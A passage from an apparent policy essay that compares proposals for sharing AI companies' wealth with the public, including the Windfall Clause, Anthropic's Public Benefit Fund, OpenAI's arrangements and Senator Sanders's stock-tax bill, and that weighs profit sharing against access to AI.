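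The clause is meant to benefit humanity as a whole, but the Oxford proposal leaves open who would distribute the money. No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause. A signatory could try to shift its profits into a subsidiary that never signed, and a company earning the equivalent of 1 percent of the world's output might be hard to take to court.

OpenAI made such a promise and later changed it. When it took outside investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake of about 26 percent, worth around $130 billion at the time. That stake may be worth more to the non-profit than the capped arrangement, unless OpenAI earns profits on the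 scale the cap was designed for.

Anthropic's plan, set out in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), pays out sooner. It commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were the $1.5 trillion value at the offering price, and each 50 percent rise were measured from the previous one, the commitment could reach 9 percent, or about $300 billion, once the company was worth $3.4 trillion.

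Five percent of $1.5 trillion is $75 billion, but the value of that stake can change quickly with the share price. At the first day's opening price of $111.50, 5 percent was worth about $100 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the next day's closing price as $88.91, which made the stake worth about $80 billion.

Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay money directly to "specific populations", and it mentions workers displaced by AI. It has ruled out lobbying and political giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company had not disclosed the baseline, who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, though it promised more details within months. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, and such companies have to disclose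 less than charitable foundations.

Anthropic may legally give away more than an ordinary company because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote, so the founders can probably approve the fund themselves if it goes to a general vote. An independent trust elects most of the board. On 22 November, after the offering, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still described the 5 percent as a plan.

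The co-founders have separately promised to give away 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Counting these shares, employees' pledges and the fund, the company says roughly 20 percent of its shares are committed to public benefit. Pollard also cites an estimate that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy, about a sixth of what rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. About 6 percent of American donations go to international causes, according to *Giving USA*. At that rate, those causes would get $2.2 billion of the new money. The share may well be higher for AI donors, since many of them follow Peter Singer, a philosopher who urges people to give to the world's poorest.

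OpenAI also proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 policy paper. It would hold a broad mix of investments and could pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no shares. The paper did not settle who would fund it. In March the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on curing diseases, jobs, resilience to AI and community programmes.

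Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would make sharing compulsory. It would levy a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the stock in a new public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). It would cover AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue and give the government equal representation on their boards and the power to block decisions that harm the public (杨 (2026), in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimated fund of $7 trillion, with a 5 percent dividend that would pay everyone in the United States about $1,000 a year. A half stake worth $7 trillion implies businesses worth $14 trillion in total, so the estimate probably includes companies such as Microsoft that earn most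 of their money from other things.

A public stake would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies it is supposed to regulate never fail, as Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. Investors might also doubt that the government would impose the tax only once, and demand higher returns before funding the next data centre. A tax on shares people own, rather than income they earn, would probably face a constitutional challenge too. But taking half the stock is the only proposal here large enough to make a visible difference to an ordinary household's income.

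| Plan | Size | What triggers it | Who benefits | Legal status | Outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | 1 to 50% of very large profits | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Humanity, by a method not yet decided | Proposal with no known signatories | Yes, by design |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Stockholder approval, then rises in value | Non-profits or chosen groups | Company plan | Allowed, with no fixed share |
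| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 80% of their shares, $112 billion | Their own decisions | Causes they choose | Personal pledges | Allowed, with no fixed share |
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% stake in 2025, and $1 billion of planned spending | None | Health, jobs and other programmes | Existing non-profit | Allowed, with no fixed share |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not stated | A government would have to create it | Citizens | Policy proposal | No |
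| Sanders's bill | 50% of shares, an estimated $7 trillion | Congress passing the law | Everyone in the US | Bill that has not passed | No |

The two plans that would give money to every citizen would both leave out people in other countries. A national government taxes for the benefit of its own voters, and most of the companies are American. Other countries can tax what a foreign company sells to their people, but Canada dropped such a tax on digital services in June 2025 under American pressure, and a poorer country would find that pressure even harder to resist.

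### Whether access matters more than money

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations, which suggests that profits are the wrong thing to share. Suppose AI companies together made $200 billion a year. Split equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, that would be $24 each. If the companies kept only 2.2 percent of the value they created, everyone else would gain about $8.9 trillion, or nearly $1,100 a person. In that case, a poor country would gain far more from helping its people use AI than from getting a share of the profits.

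But those gains aren't spread equally. The 2 billion people who are offline might gain more from $24 in cash. Many AI users are companies, and when a company uses AI to cut its costs, its shareholders gain first. Customers gain only as competition brings prices down.

The more serious reply is that the 2.2 percent comes from a period when new technology mostly raised wages. AI might replace workers instead, and more of the income would then go to whoever owns the chips, the models and the companies that use them. Workers as a group come out ahead only if

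(1 + g) × s₁ > s₀

where g is the growth in output that AI brings, s₀ is the share of output that workers earned before, and s₁ is the share they earn afterwards. If output grows by 20 percent and workers' share falls from 60 to 45 percent, they end up with 54 where they had 60 before. The economy is a fifth larger and its workers are a tenth poorer. They stay ahead only if their share remains above 50 percent.

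That could happen even if AI companies keep very little, since the money could go to the owners of banks, factories and software firms that need fewer staff. A levy on AI companies' profits would then miss most of the money, and a broader tax on capital would capture more. Workers in poor countries are the most exposed. Someone in Manila who loses a call-centre job to an American company's AI would get nothing from Sanders's dividend, and the Philippine government can't easily tax the company that made the model.

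How much profit sharing matters therefore depends on how many workers AI replaces, which nobody can yet predict. While most people keep their jobs, access to AI is worth more to them than a share of the profits, but if many lose their jobs, they will need the income more.

Profits could also pay for access. If Anthropic's fund were worth $75 billion and spent 5 percent a year, it would spend $3.75 billion a year, more than ten times the $350 million that the adaptation network and purchasing pool would cost donors. Anthropic has not announced any commitment for the fund to spend money abroad.
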